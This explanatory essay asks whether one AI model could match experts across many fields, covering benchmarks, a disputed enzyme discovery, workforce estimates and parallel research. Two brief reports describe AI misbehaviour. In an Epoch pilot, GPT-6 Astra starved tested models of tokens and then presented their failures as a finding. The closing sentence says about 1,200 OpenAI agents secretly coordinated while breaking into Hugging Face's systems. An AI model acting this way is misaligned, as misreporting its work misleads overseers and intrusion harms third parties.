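A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs. No team of specialists could look for connections in all of them, but one model that knew every field could at least try. Most pairs, such as French literature and rocket design, probably have few useful connections, so the benefit depends on how many useful ones people have missed and whether a model can recognise them.

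Published research contained unnoticed connections before language models existed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported fish oil made blood flow more easily, while others linked Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, to unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had cited both groups of papers, and no one had connected their findings. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later found a benefit for some patients.

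Early AI systems were less impressive when asked for new ideas. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi analysed research papers written by AI systems and found that many of the ideas that looked new came from existing work, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii se ceartă pe definiția plagiatului*. One of the disputed manuscripts came from The AI Scientist, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, whose developers replied that its hypotheses and applications were different even where the methods were similar. The dispute began in January 2025 and concerns models that are now old, and recent AI results in mathematics are much harder to dismiss as disguised copying. It still shows that novelty is difficult to judge, because a system that has read nearly everything can borrow from a paper that the people reading its output have never seen.

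Swanson's case is evidence that missed connections exist, though Gupta and Pruthi's suggests that a model's apparent discovery may not be a real discovery. We can't infer from either how many useful connections remain. A model would also have to pick them out from thousands of plausible candidates, which in medicine usually requires a clinical trial.

### The enzyme dispute

It can be hard to tell where a model's knowledge came from, as a dispute that began in September 2026 shows. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats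 resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

The team asked Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, using 215.6 million tokens across 949 sessions. If we count a token as a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 14,000 hours, or seven working years, to read that much text. The agents filed 19 reports for human review. One came from an agent reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, which wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

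Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across them in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The group hadn't published its findings. But it had used Claude regularly for three years, and Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

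Some of the knowledge was already public. A 2021 paper had described an enzyme of this kind in a giant virus, along with the stretch of DNA next to it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and connecting them with the enzyme and its partner gene. Mestre says his group had made that connection more than a year earlier. Other specialists had heard about his work. "Many of us know about these systems", the bioengineer Seth Shipman said, according to The Irish Times.

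Mestre says that his private material may somehow have entered Claude's training data, or that Anthropic's scientists may have known more beforehand and given more guidance than the announcement suggests. According to Scripps News, he told CNN that he finds the second explanation more plausible but can't demonstrate that the company deliberately took his work. Claude may instead have found the pattern independently, since the DNA was in the database for anyone to examine. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues support this explanation in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They say that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. However, they all work at Anthropic, and no independent reviewers have assessed the paper. Claude might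 also have recognised the repeats this way if it already had a hint about where to look.

If Mestre's drafts reached the training data, Claude held unpublished knowledge that its users thought was private, and the supposed discovery was partly recall. If people steered the search, some of the expertise was theirs. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out in a blog post quoted by Scripps News that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field. The case is good evidence that a model can find something no person has told it only if Claude worked independently.

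Even then, it would be weak evidence about combining distant fields. The agents searched a huge amount of data within one speciality, which Finkelstein calls a "needle in a haystack" search rather than an "imaginative breakthrough". Human scientists did the laboratory tests. According to Constantin, they confirmed that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs but haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

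Anthropic could help resolve the dispute by publishing its exact prompts and the complete session transcripts. Outside scientists could also give Claude the same task for a family of enzymes on which no group has unpublished results. If Claude succeeded, it would be much harder to attribute the result to someone else's drafts.

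## Testing one model's breadth against experts

The enzyme search was a single task in one speciality. A test of the breadth claim has to compare one model with experts in many fields, and the result depends heavily on the tasks they are given. An answer to a question about tax law is easier to grade than advice to a client, but answering such questions is only a small part of a tax adviser's job.

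### Examination questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was created because leading models already scored over 90% on older exams. Experts around the world wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover dozens of subjects. Each has one clear answer that a computer can check and that a quick internet search won't turn up. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by AI, reports scores below 10% for the early models GPT-4 and Claude 3, and about 25% for the later Grok 4. It puts the average for human experts above 90%. The human figure is second-hand and presumably describes experts answering questions in their own fields, since nobody could get 90% across the whole exam.

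In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, a newer variant of the exam. The ranking doesn't measure how close either model is to the experts.

Even a high total score would be weak evidence of breadth. By *ReThinker*'s count, 976 of the 2,158 text-only questions are about mathematics. A model that answered all of those correctly and missed the rest would score 45%, well above Grok 4. Computer science and biology, including medicine, make up another fifth. That leaves about 740 questions for everything else, so many subjects can have only a few. To compare a model with experts in each field, we would need a separate score for each subject and enough questions to make that score reliable.

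### Work that professionals judge

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on pieces of work instead of exam questions. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The researchers built them from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts then compared the model's version of each piece of work, such as a document or spreadsheet, with the professional's.

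When OpenAI released the test, the best model equalled or beat the professional on slightly under half of the tasks. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score at least 50%, so the best model came close to matching them. But the public part of the test has only 220 tasks, so chance alone can shift a score near 50% by six or seven points in either direction.

OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra did, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Without the actual score, we can't tell whether the model outperformed the professionals.

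Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports two criticisms of the original GDPval from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has built a rival test. First, each task gives the model every detail it needs, whereas people at work spend much of their time finding out which details matter. Second, human experts agreed with one another on only 71% of the comparisons in a sample, which makes small differences between a model and a professional hard to interpret.

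### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) went further in *Remote Labor Index* and tested AI agents on complete jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, each with a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. One client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, redesigned with a different cut of stone. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

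The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at launch, or six of 240. Within eight months, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% because evaluators had judged only 218 projects by then. The US government had restricted access to the model before they could finish. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so 15.8% may well understate what the best model can do now.

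The human baseline is strict. Each project has a professional deliverable that passed a quality check, so the professionals score 100% by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief might not always match the first. The projects are also a narrow selection of work, drawn from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, with a lot of design, video and architecture, and none that involves dealing directly with the client. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model can't replace freelance designers, but little evidence about whether it could replace lawyers.

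### Mathematics beyond the known answers

Some AI results in mathematics go beyond anything people had achieved. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which is the company's figure for its own product. The mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the score shows that one model can match many specialists in their own areas, which is a kind of breadth, though only within mathematics.

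An open problem has no known answer for a model to match. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks of points and lines in which removing any single line never disconnects points that were connected. It holds that every such network has a collection of loops that together run along each line exactly twice.

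*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In formal verification, a computer program checks every step of a proof, but people still have to check that the theorem in the computer's language is the one mathematicians care about. The term "AI-assisted" also leaves unclear how much of the thinking the mathematicians did. Kelly and colleagues are more cautious about the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, and refer only to a "reported" formalisation.

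These results show that a model can outperform experts in a field, but mathematics is an unusually favourable field. Developers can give a model millions of practice problems and check its answers automatically. This isn't possible for courtroom strategy, where a case takes months and a good argument may still lose.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new, whereas the tests so far mostly measure skills it could have acquired in training. A player enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

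ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra together, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between moves. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations to make room for more.

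Memory affected scores more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning and compresses its conversations, compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score using the same two methods.

A widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing a game doesn't forget their reasoning after each move.

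In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That is impressive, but ordinary members of the public set the baseline, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

Success at learning one game also doesn't show that a model gets better with practice. In another Epoch AI test, models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July little evidence that the models learned from experience. That was before the release of Astra, which might do better.

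### How a 90% average can hide a failure

A model can pass 90% of a job's tasks and still be unable to do the job. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by Surge AI, which sells AI training data, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would no longer meet it if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about this, but a good adviser would have warned her.

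Suppose each client's case involves ten tasks, and one of them is to look for problems that the client hasn't noticed. A model with a 90% pass rate could then be in any of these situations:

- It always does the other nine tasks well and always misses the unnoticed problem. Every case contains a failure, so it completes none of them properly.
- It fails at random on one task in ten. The chance of getting a whole case right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and someone has to check everything because the errors could be anywhere.
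- It fails only at phoning the tax office. A colleague can make the calls, and the model can do the rest.

These three models have the same average, but they would differ greatly in value to the firm. Only the third is close to doing the job, and it still needs a person.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The 65% slightly understates the models' ability in one respect, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once a model could usually do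 it in one try.

Unreliability can cause the same problem on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of simple questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four questions in a related group right to succeed, the average fell to 85.8%. This is roughly what we should expect, since a model with a 97% chance on each question gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. Most of the wrong answers came from questions about pictures, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam.

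We can't easily predict which tasks models will fail at from what people find hard. The Center for AI Safety found that models didn't do worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. They could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

### Faulty questions, leaked answers and lenient judges

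Errors in a test can make a model look worse than it is. If the answer key is wrong for ten questions out of 100, an expert who knows every answer will score 90. Coding tests have a similar problem when the automatic checks reject a program that works. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis judged nearly half the tasks in one popular coding test to be broken, although SemiAnalysis was promoting its own alternative.

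Leaked answers raise scores instead. The coding test SWE-bench, for example, uses bugs that programmers had already fixed in public code, so a model may have read the solutions during training. *Humanity's Last Exam* is also public. A score can sometimes reveal a leak. If a model scores 97 out of 100 on an exam whose key has ten wrong answers, it must have matched at least seven of them. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, but it is more likely to have seen their answers. The best check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops. Keeping most of the test private also helps, and Scale Labs has published only ten of the 240 freelance projects.

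The judge can also be wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then gave the newer GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, and AI agents are bad at that kind of computer work.

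### What a pass would require

To meet the "expert in each field" standard, one model would have to match practising specialists in every field. The tasks would have to be new and private, and some would have to require the model to find the relevant facts itself. Specialists would do the same tasks with the same files and tools, and other specialists would judge the results without knowing who had produced them.

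Such a test would take a lot of human work. Fifty tasks in each of 100 fields would make 5,000 tasks. If each took as long as the average freelance project, 28.9 hours, one set of human answers would take about 72 working years. Even 50 tasks per field is not very many, since a model that fails 5% of the time would pass all 50 about once in thirteen attempts.

SemiAnalysis' rival test is a small step in this direction. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on long assignments in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In the finance assignment, the model must work through about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company, according to Under30CEO. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni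 Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

Safety filters, rather than a lack of ability, caused some of these failures. They lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra comes first without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where the filters intervened. Every model scored zero in law, which could also mean that the grading is very strict. Giving human lawyers the same files and the same eight hours would help test this. Newer models may do better. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a different legal test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, International Business Times UK reports, but it may still have failed most of the time if Fable's rate was low.

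The evidence so far doesn't show that any model meets the expert standard. The evidence for expert-level performance is strongest in mathematics and in well-defined professional tasks where the model receives all the information it needs. It is much weaker for long projects, where a model has to find out what matters and notice its own mistakes.

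## Counting the copies and asking whether they add up

If a future model met the expert standard, at least in AI research, its developer would gain much more than one excellent researcher, because it could run copies of the model on every spare chip. Whether the model could match all human intellectual work and trigger an intelligence explosion depends partly on how many copies there are and how well they work together.

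### From tokens to researchers

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number it would need for one researcher's daily work. They put the first number at about 10¹³, or 10 trillion, for OpenAI alone. It depends on the company's inference compute, the computing power it uses to run models. The second number comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So the calculation is:

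10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers.

A day's work might take ten times more or fewer tokens than this, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers.

The result is an effective workforce, the number of human researchers whose work the copies could replace. The number of copies would be smaller. Ten trillion tokens a day is about 116 million a second, so if each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, about 2.3 million would run at once. Each would work day and night and do the work of between eight and nine researchers.

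The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways when GPT-5 was the company's main model. OpenAI's chips for running models could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The estimate from usage was within that range, at 20 trillion, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens from other software. Epoch AI settled on about 19 trillion.

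Epoch AI was less sure how many tokens make a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the output equals that of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also mentions an older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's computing power and gives only about 100,000 workers.

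These estimates are too rough for the difference between 7 million and 20 million to matter. Even the lowest is at least ten times the number of people working at the frontier laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000, including staff who aren't researchers.

### What the count takes for granted

Chan and colleagues state that the calculation assumes expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much for a day's work, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000. Such an increase is quite possible, because developers often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many attempts.

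High running costs might not last. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, as measured on five benchmarks. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than two years. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between companies, and the trend describes the cost of existing abilities, so the first system with a new ability could still be very expensive.

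The count also assumes that OpenAI uses all of its inference compute for research, although the company needs most of it to serve paying customers. But the chip estimate dates from 2025, and OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A developer today might therefore get roughly the workforce in the original estimate by using a third of its inference compute for research.

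A more basic problem is that the benchmark figure measures how much the models wrote, not whether they did a researcher's work. A model that produced 500,000 tokens of nonsense in eight hours would also count as a full-time researcher. The calculation makes sense only if we already know that the model is an expert, and the tests so far haven't shown that.

### The discount for working in parallel

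A factory that doubles its workers and machines can double its output by doing the same thing twice. The economist Phil Trammell points out that doubling the resources for research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because discovering an algorithm twice is worth hardly more than discovering it once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that more researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

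Economists usually represent this loss with an exponent, lambda (λ). If the effective workforce is *E*, the speed of research is proportional to *E*^λ. When λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work or wait for one another, so the speed rises more slowly than the workforce.

Replacing 2,000 human researchers with the equivalent of 20 million would make the workforce 10,000 times larger. The effect on the speed of research depends heavily on λ:

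| λ | Growth in workforce needed to double the speed | Speed-up from a 10,000-fold larger workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.6 | 3.2-fold | 250-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 10-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.15 | 100-fold | 4-fold |

Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, uses 0.6 in its 2025 analysis *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* but concedes that it knows of no good evidence for that value. It then assumes that half of software progress comes from researchers' thinking and half from computing power for experiments, which lowers the effective exponent to 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The last four rows of the table are therefore all plausible.

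Chan and colleagues use a much higher value, 1.40, the average of estimates for three subfields of AI. An exponent above 1 means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. That may happen in a young field, but it can't continue indefinitely. With λ at 1.40, a workforce 10,000 times larger would do research about 400,000 times faster and finish a year's work in 80 seconds. Chan and colleagues don't apply the figure to a sudden jump of this size, and they warn that such formulas may fail for extremely large workforces. Economists have checked these formulas against growth rates of a few percent a year.

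Imagining a smaller workforce can help build an intuition about λ. If λ is 0.3, a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would still make progress at half its former speed. Someone who expects a much greater slowdown should use a higher λ, at least near the present size. However, λ may be lower for a huge expansion than for a contraction. A laboratory that lost most of its staff would keep its most valuable projects, while one that gained millions of researchers would have to find them new projects, which would probably be less valuable.

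Human data may also exaggerate the loss. When a field hires more people, it may have to accept less able ones, so each new hire adds less. Copies of a model are all equally able, so adding more of them would not cause this decline.

### Faster copies or more copies

The discount for parallel work doesn't apply to speed. A researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, and each step can still build on the last. Forethought calculates the two effects separately for a laboratory that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra researchers speed up research by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make research 15 times faster, with 900 times as much total thinking.

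This suggests that a developer should prefer fewer, faster copies if its hardware allows. On Forethought's assumptions, 10,000 times as many copies working at human speed would speed up research about 16-fold. A hundred times as many, each a hundred times faster than a person, would do the same amount of thinking but speed up research about 40-fold.

The same arithmetic roughly agrees with a guess in the thought experiment *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares a normal AI company with one whose employees are 50 times slower, five times fewer and less able. The guess is that the normal company would need at most a tenth of the time to make the same progress. Forethought's exponents give a speed-up of about 11 times, before allowing for the difference in ability. The agreement is weak support, since both figures rest on judgement about a company that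 nobody has observed.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell disagrees that even with a low value of λ, a large enough workforce could make research go as fast as we like. He gives the example of engineers trying to cut the cost of each robot a factory makes. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

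AI research has similar sequences. Suppose a project would take today's researchers 1,000 days and includes 20 experiments that each last two and a half days. If the design of each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the experiments alone take 50 days. A workforce 10,000 times larger would still need at least 50 days, a speed-up of at most 20-fold, whereas the formula with λ at 0.5 gives ten days. Only faster experiments, or a way to learn the same things from fewer of them, would shorten the project further.

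Researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next, because there are too many possible experiments to run all at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights, each of which could take only two values. Just storing all the possible models with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

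The other part of the ceiling is coordination. A million researchers have to choose different projects, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology", such as accurate simulators or Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. In his model, the speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

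The effect of automating research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard formula still works. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't know which case applies, but still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

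He proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. One candidate is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that AI agents had made four of the recent contributions by April. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It proposed drawing the same cost curve for agents and finding the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. This would indicate whether additional copies are still useful better than token counts do, because it measures results.

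### Copies share their blind spots

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Several studies have measured this tendency among different models, which should be less alike than copies of a single model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

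Random choice is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Two models would also seem to share an error if both were right and the answer key was wrong. Even so, the result for accurate models is worrying for anyone who plans to have copies check one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models got grades that were too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct.

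*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Those models are old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The Colombian test also measured the effect on voting. If 15 models each had an 80% chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. In the test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes, which helps to explain the poor result. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which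 one.

Adding copies helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose we average the estimates of *n* copies and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. By a standard statistical formula, the copies are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimators. If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to about five independent estimators, and a million copies to slightly fewer than ten. This loss occurs when the copies work on the same question. If each one debugs a different program, their similarity does little harm unless they all overlook the same type of bug.

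Research also needs varied ideas, and the evidence on whether models produce them is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own style, they would all have come from one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. With a stricter comparison, they still found some excess similarity, but they also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

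An operator could therefore make copies differ by giving them different instructions or reading material. It is less clear whether this would change their scientific judgement or only their metaphors. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein, all with the same biases, might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, but expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because they can alter a model far more easily than a brain.

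### Testing teams against single agents

Experiments that compare a team of agents with a single agent give more direct evidence, though the teams are far smaller than the workforce in the calculation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts short programming problems with tasks that require many steps and constant interaction with their surroundings. On a set of short programming problems, performance rose steadily as agents joined the team and reached 89% with five. This pattern does not hold for the longer, interactive tasks, where a single agent has the whole history in one memory, but team members have to tell one another what they have done, and a mistake by one can spread to the rest.

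*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the case of identical copies, because all the agents in a team run on the same model. Adding agents didn't consistently improve logical reasoning. In formal logic, a single agent got the same score on every run, but the scores of five-agent teams had a standard deviation of 12.71%. In college computer science, a single agent scored 56.86% and larger teams did worse. The experiment suggests that discussion among copies can introduce errors as well as correct them.

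The way a team divides its work can make a great difference. In *WybeCoder*, a project on programs with machine-checked proofs, GPT-5 worked on each problem with a limited number of calls to the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that for agents working in sequence, starting a second, independent attempt became better than continuing the first after about 22 calls. For a system that split each proof into smaller goals and let its parts share their progress, that point came after about 1,200 calls. Good organisation let a single attempt make use of more than 50 times as many calls. This sort of technology raises Trammell's ceiling, although proofs are unusually easy to divide and check.

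Unequal token budgets often make such comparisons unfair. A team may do better simply because it used many times more tokens than the single agent, which might also have improved with a larger budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a better design, in which the team and the single agent attempt the same 50 tasks three times each, and the limit on the tokens the team may generate is based on how many the single agent used. It also describes an earlier rule for predicting whether teams will help. The rule was right about this in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but all 16 involved agents working without a user. The rule would need further tests before it could be extended from small teams to millions of copies.

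### What copies have that people lack

Most of the discounts above come from experience with human researchers, who have limitations that copies don't share. Researchers can leave to found a competitor, which copies presumably won't do. A new employee may also need months to learn how a laboratory works, whereas an operator can give a new copy the complete working notes of an existing one. Trammell thinks this could make copies much easier to coordinate than people, which might allow a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together.

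Their greatest advantage might be the ability to pool what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this makes digital intelligence fundamentally different from ours. His argument has four steps:

1. Copies of a digital model have identical weights, even when they run on different computers.
2. Each copy can study different material and calculate how its weights should change.
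3. The copies can average these changes and all adopt the result, so that each benefits from what the others studied.
4. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections. They have to explain what they know, and a sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a large model can exchange trillions.

Developers already use this procedure in training, where thousands of chips process different examples and combine their adjustments after each step. But averaging works best for lessons that many copies encounter, so it doesn't guarantee that every copy immediately knows what one copy has learned. If only one copy in 10,000 comes across a fact, its adjustment has very little weight in the average. This fits the experiment with invented biographies, in which models had to see each fact many times.

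The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel builds on this idea in his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argues that models are much less useful than human employees because they don't improve at a job by doing it. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. But a model that could learn on the job might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further improvements to its algorithms, because its copies would do every job in the economy and it would combine all their experience.

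The model would gain depth in each job as well as breadth, which strengthens the argument. Suppose 10,000 copies each do one accountant's work for a year. A problem that turns up once in a thousand working years would reach the model about ten times, while most human accountants would never see it. Lee's point about textbooks still applies to ordinary cases, since the model would learn very little from its ten-thousandth routine tax return. The gain would come from rare cases, which are often where an expert is most valuable.

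Patel's conclusion depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. Many employers wouldn't let the model's developer train on their confidential work. The model would also have to learn new things without forgetting old ones, a familiar problem for models trained on one task after another. Even then, experience of existing jobs wouldn't necessarily give it ideas that no person could have had, so it might still fall short of a quality superintelligence.

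Epoch AI similarly argues that millions of digital workers could learn missing skills very quickly if they learned from real work and shared the results. In late 2026, models can do part of this. They can keep notes and compress long conversations, as GPT-6 Astra did in the unfamiliar games, and copies can read one another's notes. Chan and colleagues recount that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board while breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

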